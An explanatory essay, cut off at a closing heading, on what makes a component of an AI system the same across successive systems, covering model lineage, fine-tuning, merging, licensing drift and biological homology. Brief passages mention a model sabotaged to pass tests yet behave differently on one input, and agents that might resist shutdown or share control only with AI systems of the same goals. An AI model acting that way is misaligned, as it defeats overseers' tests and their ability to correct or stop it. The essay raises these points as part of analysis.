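# What makes a component the same across successive AI systems

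## What is carried over from one AI system to the next

A component of an AI system is anything in it that one can single out and compare, from a whole network down to a single direction in its internal activity. Developers seldom build a system from nothing. They download a network that someone else trained, adapt it, perhaps combine it with another, and publish the result, which other developers then adapt in turn. This raises the question of when a part of a newer system counts as the same component as a part of an older one. "The same component" can mean a part that descends from the earlier one by copying, or a part that works in the same way, whatever its history.

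### Weights, architecture and components

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its architecture is the plan of those steps, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. The weights are the numbers used in those steps. The network learns them in training, and they determine what it computes. A mid-sized image network has about 85 million weights. Architecture alone is weak evidence of where a network came from. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, give the example of DINO, MAE and CLIP, three well-known image models that all use the ViT-B architecture but are otherwise unrelated.

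Training usually starts with random weights, which a program adjusts in small steps to improve the network's outputs on the training examples. Training the same architecture on the same data from different random weights produces a different final set of weights, even when the two finished networks perform about equally well. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Any checkpoint can become the starting point for another model, and version numbers do not reliably show which one was used. For example, versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the image generator Stable Diffusion were both trained from the same earlier checkpoint, so 1.4 is not a continuation of 1.3.

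The largest components are whole networks inside bigger systems. For example, the builder of a system that answers questions about photographs may use a ready-made image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other parts can use. An adapter is a much smaller component, a set of extra weights that modifies a network without replacing it. Within a network there are layers, and the layers of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) contain attention heads, which determine which parts of the input influence which others. Anyone with the weights can locate a layer or a head because the architecture specifies where it is. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that appears to stand for one concept, such as a colour or a language. Researchers have to search for features because no entry in the weights file corresponds to one.

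Smaller components, such as adapters, also depend on what surrounds them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 40 public adapters at random for each of two families of language models and checked them against one specified base model per family. Six of the 80 passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% targeted a different base model from the one specified. These adapters may work well on the models they were made for, so the figure measures mismatch and is little guide to quality. But an exact copy of an adapter may not do what the original did if it is attached to the wrong model.

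### How a component reaches a later system

The simplest way to carry over a model's weights is to copy them exactly. Engineers can confirm an exact copy with a hash, a short code computed from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. Quantization changes the hash because it converts the weights to a coarser number format, often to save memory. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes at ordinary precision, while the quantized version of one such model, Mistral-7B, used in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) takes up 4.4. Almost every stored value differs a little from the original, but the network is meant to behave much as before. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports searching model names and tags for terms that suggest quantization, because Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has no single label for quantized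 versions.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, starting from its weights, and may change all of them. In the popular method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small matrix added to each chosen layer. A developer can keep these matrices as a separate adapter or merge them into the network. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little, usually by setting them to zero. In one experiment, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen kept only 855,234 of 85,524,480 weights, about 1%.

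Upcycling starts a larger model from the duplicated weights of a smaller one. A developer might copy one block of a network eight times and let the copies diverge in training, so that one old part has eight successors in the new model. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this works only if the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base. A merged component therefore has several parents, which share an ancestor.

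Two ways of building a new model from an older one copy no weights. In distillation, a developer trains the new model to imitate the older one's outputs. In retraining from scratch, the developer reuses the architecture, and perhaps the data and the training program, but starts from new random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returns separate verdicts for copies, quantized copies, fine-tunes and merges. They exclude distillation from its scope because comparing weights cannot reveal it.

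A model or component is a descendant of an earlier one if its weights were made by copying and changing the earlier one's weights. Its lineage is the chain of copying and change that links them. Under these definitions, a distilled model is not a descendant of its teacher, however similar their behavior. The definitions leave open whether the two contain the same component in some other sense.

### Persisting and being alike

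A bicycle that gets new tyres and a coat of paint is still the bicycle its owner bought, although it looks different. Philosophers call this numerical identity. Two new bicycles from the same production line are separate objects that look the same, which philosophers call qualitative identity. People rarely confuse the two kinds of identity with bicycles, because a bicycle is in only one place at a time and someone could, in principle, follow it from the shop to the scrapyard.

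Copying an encoder's file leaves the original in place and creates a second file with the same numbers. There are then two stored files but one pattern of numbers, as two printed books can contain the same novel. If someone trains one of the files further, there are two patterns with a shared history up to the moment of copying, and it is no longer obvious what "the encoder" refers to. If the owner had deleted the original during the copying, most people would say that the encoder had moved.

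Whether something counts as the same across AI systems depends partly on what kind of thing it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which trained language models on different accounts of what "I" refers to, needed separate criteria for sameness, persistence and ceasing to exist. When "I" meant the weights, any occurrence of the same array of numbers counted as the same "I", wherever it ran. When "I" meant an objective, any system that pursued the objective counted, whatever its weights. The experimenters stipulated these criteria for training, so they are not evidence about which account is correct, but they do show that "same" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the kind of thing being compared.

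### Five encoders

In a hypothetical example, a company trains an image encoder, E1, for its system A. Four later encoders all have E1's architecture.

| Encoder | Where it sits | Starting weights | Training after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | system A | random | full training on a large set of photographs |
| E2 | system B | exact copy of E1 | none: the weights stay frozen |
| E3 | system C | exact copy of E1 | fine-tuning on medical scans |
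| E4 | a fourth system | new random draw | the same data and method as E1 |
| E5 | a fifth system | new random draw | training to imitate E1's outputs |

*NinaXander* (2026) provides a real case like E2. It joined two language models of different architectures through a trained adapter, kept both models frozen, and recorded a hash of each so that anyone can check which files were used. The hashes don't show whether a frozen model plays the same role in its new system. System B may use E2's output for a purpose that E1's output never served in system A.

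Suppose an auditor has found that E1 often fails to recognise wheelchairs, and she wants to know which of the other four encoders to test again. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a known bias in one model is information about its descendants. She therefore has reason to look closely at E2 and E3, though she can't infer from this whether the medical scans weakened the fault in E3. If the fault came from the photographs, it could also appear in E4, which has no weights from E1. E5 learned from E1's outputs and may have learned E1's mistakes.

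The company that owns E1 may instead be concerned with whether the makers of the other systems owe it anything under the licence. Licences sometimes change along a lineage. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that the licence differed in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded links between a parent model and one derived from it. The changes were mostly from restrictive terms towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but the licences that most often replaced it, Apache-2.0 and MIT, contain no such provision. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model they used, even where that model came with complete licensing documents.

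People sometimes disagree about whether one model was derived from another. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis of model weights that pointed to a link between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

A researcher who has worked out how E1 detects edges or faces is less interested in ownership. She wants to know whether her explanation holds for other encoders, and E4 may interest her more than E2, which is an exact copy of E1 and leaves her little to discover. Work on language models indicates that an explanation can carry over from one network to another and still fail on a third that performs the same task. One much-studied task is to complete a sentence with the right name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the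 drink to". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports earlier findings that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 solve it with the same circuit, meaning the same arrangement of internal parts working together. The Pythia models, another family, consistently use a different circuit.

### How much reuse there is, and how little of it anyone records

In the largest survey of this reuse at the time, Laufer and colleagues covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 recorded cases of one model fine-tuned from another. One modest family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members in five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions come directly from the base model, and only two of those fine-tunes have offspring of their own. Some other lineages run to nearly forty generations. Members of a family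 resemble one another in their recorded traits more than random pairs of models do.

The site has grown since. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models, 1,145,805 of them from 2025. Counts of descendants are much less settled than counts of models. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's report of the same month, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number on its site at 151,448.

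Such counts depend on what uploaders choose to write down, which is usually very little. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen examined over 800,000 models on Hugging Face and concluded that over 60% lacked information about their heritage. At least 36% had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. They used a language model to read the remaining cards and found that about 35% of those contained nothing useful about where the model came from. Even the informative cards often named only the original ancestor. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which would leave about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total, with a documented parent.

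Some of the blanks behind the 60% figure are correct, because models trained from a random start have no parent to report. Later papers have also overstated the finding, claiming that over 60% of models have no documentation at all, whereas Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of theirs. Newer figures on parentage do agree with the older ones. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent.

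An entry in the parent field isn't proof either, since Hugging Face does not require or verify it. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both the people who publish models and those who reuse them rank undocumented base models among the most serious obstacles to tracing lineage. Someone who finds an encoder on the site will often have only the weights to go on when deciding whether it is an E3 or an E4.

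## Saying which kind of sameness is claimed

The claim that E3, the encoder fine-tuned on medical scans, is the same encoder as E1 is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the kind of sameness. The two don't have the same weights, but they are the same by descent, because E3 began as a copy of E1 and was then trained further. They may also give matching results on ordinary photographs, though someone would have to check.

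Engineers seldom say which kind of sameness they mean when they give a model a name and a version number, retrain it when its accuracy drops, and call the result an update of the same system. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this practice depends on choices about what counts as the same, and that people rarely state these choices even though laws such as the EU's AI Act require AI systems to be identifiable. Glukhov concludes that neither behaviour nor internal structure can identify a trained model without such a choice.

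### What tests of behaviour can show

Two models compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input, and many users would be happy to treat such models as one. A single differing output disproves the claim that two models compute the same function, but matching outputs can't prove it unless every input has been tried. Trying every input is impossible in practice even for small images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

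The argument has limited force because almost all of those pictures are noise that no user will ever submit. If a tester draws 3,000 images at random from those a hospital processes, and two models label all of them alike, she can be 95% confident that the models disagree on no more than about 0.1% of such images. So a finite test can support a claim of approximate agreement, as long as the claim is limited to inputs from a stated source.

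The test offers little protection against sabotage. Glukhov is concerned about a model altered to pass every test but behave differently on one particular input, which a random sample would almost never contain. Glukhov still accepts claims of equal behaviour if the speaker specifies the range of inputs and the tolerance, so the criticism is mainly of people who leave these out.

Glukhov also contrasts trained models with conventional software, which engineers can, at least in principle, test against a specification. Nobody writes down in advance what a trained model should do with each input. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because most conventional programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all. Engineers can sometimes read two programs and prove that they are equivalent instead, and this is occasionally possible with neural networks too.

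### Different weights that compute the same function

Networks P and Q each have one input, two hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the two products. P and Q have the following weights.

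| Weight | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden unit | 2 | −1 |
| Input to second hidden unit | −1 | 2 |
| First hidden unit to output | 3 | 5 |
| Second hidden unit to output | 5 | 3 |

For an input of 4, P's hidden values are 8 and 0, and its output is 3 × 8 + 5 × 0 = 24. Q's hidden values are 0 and 8, and its output is 5 × 0 + 3 × 8 = 24. For an input of −4, both networks output 20. They agree on every other input too, because Q has the same two units as P in the opposite order, and the order of addition doesn't change a sum. This reasoning proves, without testing, that the networks behave the same, even though all four stored weights differ between them.

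A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input is a function-preserving symmetry. Swapping two hidden units is one example, but only if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together. If a developer averages P and Q weight by weight, ignoring the order of their units, both incoming weights become 0.5 and both outgoing weights become 4. The averaged network outputs 16 for an input of 4, although P and Q both output 24. Models fine-tuned from a common base usually avoid this problem because their units are still in the same order.

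A layer of *n* hidden units has *n*! possible orders, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Three units have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. The ViT-B image architecture has hidden layers of 3,072 units, and the number of possible orders for one of these layers has more than 9,000 digits. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the others, so the total for the network is the product of the numbers for its layers.

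Other symmetries are continuous, so they give infinitely many equivalent settings. Attention heads compare two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. For the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6. If both lists are treated as arrows and turned by a right angle, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the result is still 0.6. In the basic form of attention, any other angle would work equally well. Many networks also contain a normalisation step that subtracts the average from each value in a list and rescales the results, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same.

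Glukhov goes too far in inferring that internal structure gives no reliable way to tell one trained model from another. A number that can be written as both 1/2 and 2/4 still has an identity. P and Q can likewise count as the same if "the same" means having equal weights after some reordering of the hidden units. To apply this rule, an engineer could list every network's units in order of incoming weight, smallest first, which would make P's weights identical to Q's. Glukhov recommends conventions of this kind and calls them gauge fixes, a term from physics.

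Choosing such a rule is a convention, as Glukhov says, but whether two networks satisfy the chosen rule is a matter of fact. The choice also depends on what one wants to know. A rule that ignores the order of the units suits a question about function, but it discards evidence about history, because copying normally preserves that order and independent training does not reproduce it.

Glukhov also discusses the training process as a basis for identity. E1 and E4 were trained on the same data with the same method but started from different random weights. Someone who identifies models by process has to say whether the random start is part of it. E1 and E4 are products of the same process only if it isn't.

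### Relations that hold along chains

People use sameness to sort things into groups and count the groups. This requires an equivalence relation, which meets three conditions. Everything must have the relation to itself (reflexivity). If *a* has it to *b*, then *b* must have it to *a* (symmetry). If *a* has it to *b* and *b* has it to *c*, then *a* must have it to *c* (transitivity). Having the same birthday meets all three, but living within a mile of someone fails transitivity, because two people who each live within a mile of a third can live more than a mile from each other.

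*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the usual philosophical form of a criterion of identity. Two things of a given kind are the same if and only if they stand in a certain equivalence relation, which depends on the kind. For mathematical sets, the relation is having the same members. For stored networks, it could be having equal weights, or having equal weights after reordering. But some of the relations people are most likely to use in practice fail one of the conditions for an equivalence relation.

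For example, a buyer might treat two models as the same if they label at most 1% of a test set differently. Suppose the set has 10,000 images. A developer fine-tunes model M0 into M1, which changes the labels of 100 images, and then fine-tunes M1 into M2, which changes the labels of 100 others. Each new model passes the buyer's test when compared with the one before, but M0 and M2 differ on 200 images, or 2%, and fail it. If every further round changes the labels of 100 new images, M40 differs from M0 on 40% of the set, although each model still passes when compared with the one before. Forty rounds is roughly the length of the longest lineages on record at Hugging Face. Real differences may grow more slowly, because later training can affect the same images again or reverse earlier changes.

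The buyer could repair the relation in several ways, each with a drawback. She could require identical labels on all 10,000 images, which is transitive but treats one changed label as a new model. She could compare every version with M0 instead of with its neighbours. This stops the drift, but two models that each differ from M0 on 1% of the images may differ from each other on 2%. Or she could divide accuracy into bands, as Ferrario does in a toy example with bands of 90% and above, 70% up to 90%, and below 70%. Being in the same band is transitive, but models with accuracies of 90% and 99% then count as equal, while models with 89.9% and 90% do not.

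"Descends from" fails for a different reason. E3 descends from E1, but not the other way round. The relation holds along chains, so it can put models in order, but it can't sort them into groups. The direction is often what people need to know, for example to find out whose licence came first. Counting two models as the same whenever either descends from the other would make the relation work both ways, but it would no longer hold along chains. E2 and E3 would each be the same as E1 but not as each other, because neither descends from the other.

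"Shares an ancestor with" fails for whole systems that combine parts from different sources, although it works in both directions and looks like the natural fix. Suppose three companies each combine an image encoder and a language model into a system that answers questions about pictures.

| System | Source of the encoder | Source of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| X | encoder V | language model L |
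| Y | encoder V | language model M |
| Z | encoder W | language model M |

If V, W, L and M are unrelated, X and Y share the ancestor V, Y and Z share the ancestor M, and X and Z share no ancestor. This problem does not arise if the claim is about components. The encoders of X and Y have a common origin, and so do the language models of Y and Z, but the encoders and the language models share no ancestry with each other.

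This works only if each component traces back to a single set of random starting weights. An average of two models fine-tuned from the same base meets this condition, but an average of two models with unrelated starting weights doesn't, and the problem returns inside the component. If a developer has stacked layers from two unrelated models, one can restore the relation by making a separate claim about each layer.

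### When one component has two successors

Copying creates a problem that no choice of tolerance solves. Suppose the owner of E1 copies it twice and deletes the original file. A hospital fine-tunes one copy on medical scans, and a mapping company fine-tunes the other on satellite pictures. There is equally good reason to regard each resulting encoder as E1 in a later state. But if both are strictly identical to E1, they must be identical to each other, by symmetry and transitivity. They aren't, because their weights differ and the hospital can delete its encoder without affecting the mapping company's.

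Nothing about the copies supports the claim that only the hospital's encoder is E1. If we say instead that E1 no longer exists, its survival depends on whether there is another copy elsewhere, because E1 would merely have moved if the hospital's copy had been the only one.

Philosophers call such cases fission. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies. Both of the people who wake up remember the earlier life. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than identity, because one earlier person can have this continuity with two later ones. David Lewis had tried to keep identity as what matters in his essay "Survival and Identity" (1976), by holding that two people existed all along and shared their lives until the split. Applied to E1,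 Lewis's view implies that the file contained two encoders before anyone copied it, so an auditor could not count the encoders in a file without knowing what people would later do with it.

Parfit's approach is easier to apply to AI components. One can say that the hospital's encoder continues E1, meaning that copying and later changes to the weights connect the two, without saying that it *is* E1. A component can have any number of continuations. In upcycling, every copy of a duplicated block continues the old block, so nobody has to decide which is the original. Anyone who wants an equivalence relation can use "goes back to the same random starting weights", which puts E1 and both of its successors in one group without making them one encoder.

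### Proposals for counting whole systems

Ferrario compares systems by their function and trustworthiness, not their weights. His criterion adapts a theory of artefacts by Carrara and Vermaas, who identify an artefact by its function, its operational principle (the rules by which its parts work together) and the normal arrangement of those parts. AI systems rarely have a normal arrangement, so Ferrario leaves it out. He uses trustworthiness to express the operational principle. Designers commit to maintaining certain capabilities, such as accuracy above 90% or a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups, and these commitments make up the system's trustworthiness profile. Two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same function, the same profile and the same overall level of trustworthiness. A system persists from one time to another if all three are the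 same at both times.

Ferrario's criterion gives a sensible result for two copies of a tool for finding bone fractures, bought by two hospitals on the same day. One hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other does not, and after some time the tools differ in reliability. For Ferrario they are no longer the same system, which is useful for a patient to know. But his criterion also counts two parcel-sorting machines as identical if their trustworthiness levels match, even though they use different deep learning models and may differ in accuracy and safety. Ferrario accepts this and remarks that the warehouse's managers might not. Because he allows a function to be described in any amount of detail, he could distinguish the machines by, for instance, naming the type of network. The result would then depend on how much detail someone chose to include, which is close to Glukhov's point.

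Ferrario's example of a fitness app raises a more serious problem. A bug lowers the app's trustworthiness, engineers replace the model, and trustworthiness returns to its original level. Ferrario says that the app did not persist. But his formal conditions compare only two moments, and the app's function, profile and level of trustworthiness are the same before the bug and after the repair. He describes the criterion as relying on a continuous path between the two moments, but the conditions don't require one. When the definition compares two systems, it also assumes that both went into service at the same time, so it doesn't cover comparing a system with its later replacement.

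Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces every plank over time, to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Their imaginary agent starts as a model called Claude 6.1 and gradually receives new weights, new standing instructions from its developer and new conversations. They say that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much of this change the agent can survive. Copying adds the problem of branching. Someone may copy only the weights, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation as well, so two copies can preserve different parts of the original.

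For legal purposes, Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, because a penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if it affects that agent's goals. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If both are content whenever either succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and the law should treat them as one. The same reasoning applies to a company's promise to preserve the weights of a model it shuts down. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a promise can make an agent less likely to resist shutdown only if the preserved weights share the agent's goals. The weights may not share those goals if they come partly from one conversation.

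Goals are hard to observe, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Their solution is a new kind of registered company that humans own and AI systems run. They expect that AI systems, because they need money and computing power, will share control only with others that have the same goals. This is a prediction about an institution that does not exist yet. A more basic objection to using goals to compare components is that an image encoder or an attention head has no goals of its own.

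Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much writing about language models assumes an answer to the question of identity without a framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, drawing on an analogy with software and on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. The software analogy explains why one question can have several correct answers. A word processor can be one product with twelve releases and a million installed copies. Separating levels prevents people from arguing about a count when they are counting different things. But any scheme of levels still needs a criterion of sameness within each level. Knowing that we are counting releases doesn't settle whether a small correction makes a new release, just as knowing that we are counting models doesn't settle whether a short round of fine-tuning makes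 a new model.

### Stating a claim

Glukhov asks anyone who compares models to state the equivalence relation and whether it concerns function, structure or process. The cases above suggest that a claim should also name the component, the tolerance and the purpose. Here are four such claims about the encoders from the previous section.

| Component | Relation | Tolerance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
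| E2 and E1, whole encoders | equal stored weights | none | deciding whether tests of E1 on its own also apply to E2 |
| E3 and E1, whole encoders | E3 continues E1 | any amount of later training | finding out which licence terms may apply to E3 |
| E4 and E1, whole encoders | same architecture, data and training method | different random start | learning whether the method regularly produces encoders that miss wheelchairs |
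| E5 and E1, each with the same classifier attached | same label for each image | at most 100 differences on a named set of 10,000 photographs | deciding whether E5 can replace E1 in system A |

The relation need not be an equivalence relation. "Continues" runs in only one direction, which suits a question about licences. The tolerance of 100 images is harmless if the company replaces its encoder once. If it replaces the encoder every year, it should compare each new one with E1 as well as with the previous one, because small changes could otherwise add up to a large one without any encoder failing the test.

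The purpose also affects which things are worth comparing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a proposal for identifying what a user is talking to in a conversation with a language model. The proposal requires, among other things, that the thing processes the user's inputs and persists through the conversation. A stored file of weights fails the first requirement because it processes nothing, but it may be what a licence covers.

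Someone who suspects sabotage needs a stricter kind of sameness than someone who wants a replacement of similar quality. Agreement between E1 and E2 on 10,000 photographs would not reassure the person who suspects sabotage, but matching hashes would.

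## Choosing between shared descent and shared mechanism

The owner of E1 who regards E3 as her encoder in a later state is relying on history, while a researcher who says that E1 and E4 detect edges in the same way is relying on how the two encoders work. Biologists have faced a similar choice since the nineteenth century, because some parts of different animals seem to be the same part even though they differ in shape and use. Biologists call this sameness homology, and their debate about it has produced the most developed account of how a part can change and remain the same part.

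### Homology and analogy

In 1843, before Darwin published his theory of evolution, the British anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". He defined an analogue as a part of one animal that has the same function as a part of another. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologues because both are forelimbs, although bats fly and whales swim. A bat's wing and a fly's wing are analogues because both keep an animal in the air, but the fly's wing isn't a forelimb and has no bones.

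Owen's definition gives no method for recognising the same organ in different animals. Brigandt's *Homology* describes two methods that anatomists of the time used. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire compared positions. A bone's shape may vary from species to species, but the bone usually adjoins the same bones, and the same nerves run to the same muscles. Karl Ernst von Baer traced organs back through the embryo to see whether they grew from the same beginnings. He concluded that the air tubes of insects are a different organ from the windpipe of vertebrates, although both carry air.

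These methods sometimes gave different answers. Later biologists disagreed about where the paired fins of fish came from. Those who compared adult fish favoured an origin in the hindmost gill arches, while those who studied embryos favoured folds along the animal's sides. Brigandt reports that they never settled the disagreement, and that many young researchers came to see such questions as too subjective and turned to experiments on embryos.

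After Darwin, biologists explained homology by common ancestry. Bats and whales both have forelimbs because they inherited them from an ancestor that had forelimbs. Common ancestry also became the usual definition of homology, but for decades biologists still identified homologues by position and embryonic origin and drew family trees afterwards. Since the second half of the twentieth century, they have first inferred a tree from many traits at once, then asked whether a single origin in one ancestor best explains which species have the part. They now treat a shared position in the body only as fallible evidence of homology.

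### One part in many states

*Homology thinking* (Ereshefsky, 2012) uses the standard distinction between a character, which is a part that recurs in many species, and its character states, which are the forms it takes in particular species. The mammalian forelimb is a character, and the human arm, the bat's wing and the whale's flipper are its character states. Two limbs can therefore be the same character even if they differ in almost every measurement.

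Richard Prum and Alan Brush distinguished five states of feathers, from an unbranched follicle, through a tuft of barbs, to surfaces of interlocking barbs. They treated all five as states of one character that first appeared in dinosaurs.

The distinction doesn't specify when a change of state becomes a change of character. Ereshefsky describes a common view that a new character arises when evolution duplicates the developmental basis of an old one, or alters it enough, and the result becomes an established part of the body. People can disagree about how much alteration is enough, but the distinction still prevents the mistake of treating any difference between two parts as proof that they aren't the same part.

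### The argument for history

On the historical account, two parts are homologous if both descend from the same part in a common ancestor. The best argument for this account is that history explains details that function leaves unexplained. Ereshefsky asks why insects have two pairs of wings and bats have one. According to the biologist Sean Carroll, insect wings evolved from the gills of ancient crustaceans, which had many such appendages, and the number later fell to two pairs. Bat wings evolved from mammalian forelimbs, and mammals only ever had one pair of those. Neither explanation requires the number of wings to be the best one for flying.

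An explanation by function, by contrast, covers features that every kind of wing shares. Wings are rigid because they need a fairly flat surface to produce lift, but this doesn't explain why a bat's wing stretches across several fingers while a pterosaur's hung from one. Ereshefsky argues that this difference between the two kinds of explanation is general. Wings have evolved more than twenty times, so wings as a group vary more than any one homologue among them, such as bird wings. Someone can infer that a part has hollow bones from knowing that it is a bird's wing, but not from knowing only that it is a wing.

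Some of these explanations need more than a starting point. To explain why insects have only two pairs of wings, Carroll also cites several later duplications of genes that suppress the growth of appendages. Ereshefsky calls such an explanation path-dependent, because the outcome depends on later events as well as on the ancestor.

Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, collect the main objections to the historical account. Each embryo grows its own limbs instead of receiving them from its parents, so the supposed line of forelimbs has a gap in every generation. Ancestry also fails to explain what keeps a part the same through great changes. And it seems to leave out repeated parts of one body, such as the front and hind legs of a horse, which biologists often regard as versions of the same part.

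### The argument for development

On the developmental account, two parts are homologous if the same mechanism in the embryo produces them. This explains why a limb reappears in each generation. It also explains how one part can change without disturbing the rest. Ereshefsky describes the mechanisms as modules, such as networks of genes that regulate one another, and a change in one module leaves the others working. *Typology now* (Brigandt 2007) argues that a developmental account of homology explains both the limits on how a body can evolve and its capacity to evolve at all.

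Experiments support the account too. The gene Ultrabithorax is active in the hindwings of insects. When researchers switch it off, a forewing grows in the hindwing's place, which no one could have predicted from ancestry alone. Krickel and Goddu cite this experiment as evidence that some mechanisms determine which part grows, while others determine its colour or shape.

Evolution can replace the mechanism that produces a part and keep the part. Brian Hall's example is the separation of fingers and toes. In most four-limbed vertebrates, the cells between the future digits die at a set stage of the embryo's growth, which leaves gaps. In salamanders and newts, the digits separate because they grow at a different rate from the tissue between them. Hall still regards the digits as homologous, and thinks that growth replaced cell death in the salamander line. Anyone who requires homologous parts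 to share a developmental process must say that a salamander's toes and a lizard's toes are different parts.

Biologists call such cases hierarchical disconnect, meaning that a part is homologous at one level while its causes at a lower level are not. Another of the many examples is the gut, which forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from its floor in lampreys, and from both in amphibians. Conversely, the gene pax-6 is important for the eyes of both insects and vertebrates, although these eyes did not evolve from a common ancestral eye. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) cites Gavin de Beer's general conclusion from 1971 that sharing the same genes is neither necessary nor sufficient for structures to be homologous.

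The mating songs of one grasshopper family give especially clear evidence of shared descent. Most species in the family sing by rubbing their hind legs against their wings. One species sings with its jaws but still moves its hind legs in the old way, without touching its wings. Because the leg movement makes no sound, the song's present function doesn't explain it, but descent from ancestors that sang with their legs does.

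A supporter of the developmental account could reply that the argument from these cases is circular, since only someone who already accepts the historical account would call the digits homologous. This reply is consistent, but few biologists have been willing to accept its consequences. Günter Wagner, the most prominent advocate of the developmental definition, came to hold that developmental explanations concern the same homologue only if its instances are historically continuous.

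### Attempts to combine the two accounts

Ereshefsky keeps both accounts. Development explains how a part forms in each animal, and ancestry determines which part it is. The developmental module also has an ancestry, and its contents can change along the way. In the digits, one module split into two branches, and growth replaced cell death in one of them. This removes the conflict between the accounts, but if evolution can replace everything in a module, then "the same module" means little more than "a module in the same line of descent". Development still explains much, but it no longer helps to decide what counts as the same.

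James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner give development a larger role. They propose that a part's identity comes from a character identity mechanism, a developmental mechanism that evolution rarely replaces. Krickel and Goddu compare this mechanism's place in development to the knot of a bow tie. Many interchangeable earlier processes lead into the knot, and many later processes lead out of it and shape the result, but no other process can substitute for the knot itself.

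A vertebrate limb starts as unspecialised tissue in the embryo. This tissue forms a limb bud with four signalling centres that depend on and reinforce one another. One centre sets the front-to-back direction, and another sets the direction from the body to the tip. The result is a basic limb, which later processes turn into an arm, a wing or a flipper. If this mechanism fails, the animal grows no proper limb and is unlikely to leave offspring, so the mechanism persists while the processes around it change. Digit separation would presumably be one of the later processes, in which case salamanders would no longer be a counterexample.

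This account depends on evidence that such a mechanism exists for each part in question. It also needs a way to judge whether the mechanism in a mouse is the same as the one in a fish. DiFrisco, Love and Wagner answer that biologists can trace the mechanisms through evolution as homologues, so the account still relies on shared descent to identify the mechanisms. DiFrisco had argued earlier, in a 2018 talk called *Developmental Homology and the De-coupling of Levels of Evolution*, that biologists can identify and explain homologues without tying them to their developmental causes.

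The philosopher Jun Otsuka formalized the combination in "The Causal Homology Concept" (2017). A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two graphs match if one can pair their points so that every arrow in either graph corresponds to an arrow in the other. Otsuka defines homology as a match between the causal graphs of developmental mechanisms that holds along lines of descent from a common ancestor. Suppose that in one species a gene affects a tissue and the tissue affects a bone. The graph of a related species matches if it has the same two arrows, even if the effects are stronger or weaker, but not if the gene also affects the bone directly.

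Otsuka's definition requires both common ancestry and a shared mechanism, and it counts a mechanism as shared when the causal graphs match. Whether they match depends on which variables the graphs include. The graphs for lizard and salamander digits differ if they include cell death, but match if they show only a limb bud that gives rise to separate digits.

### From organs to abilities

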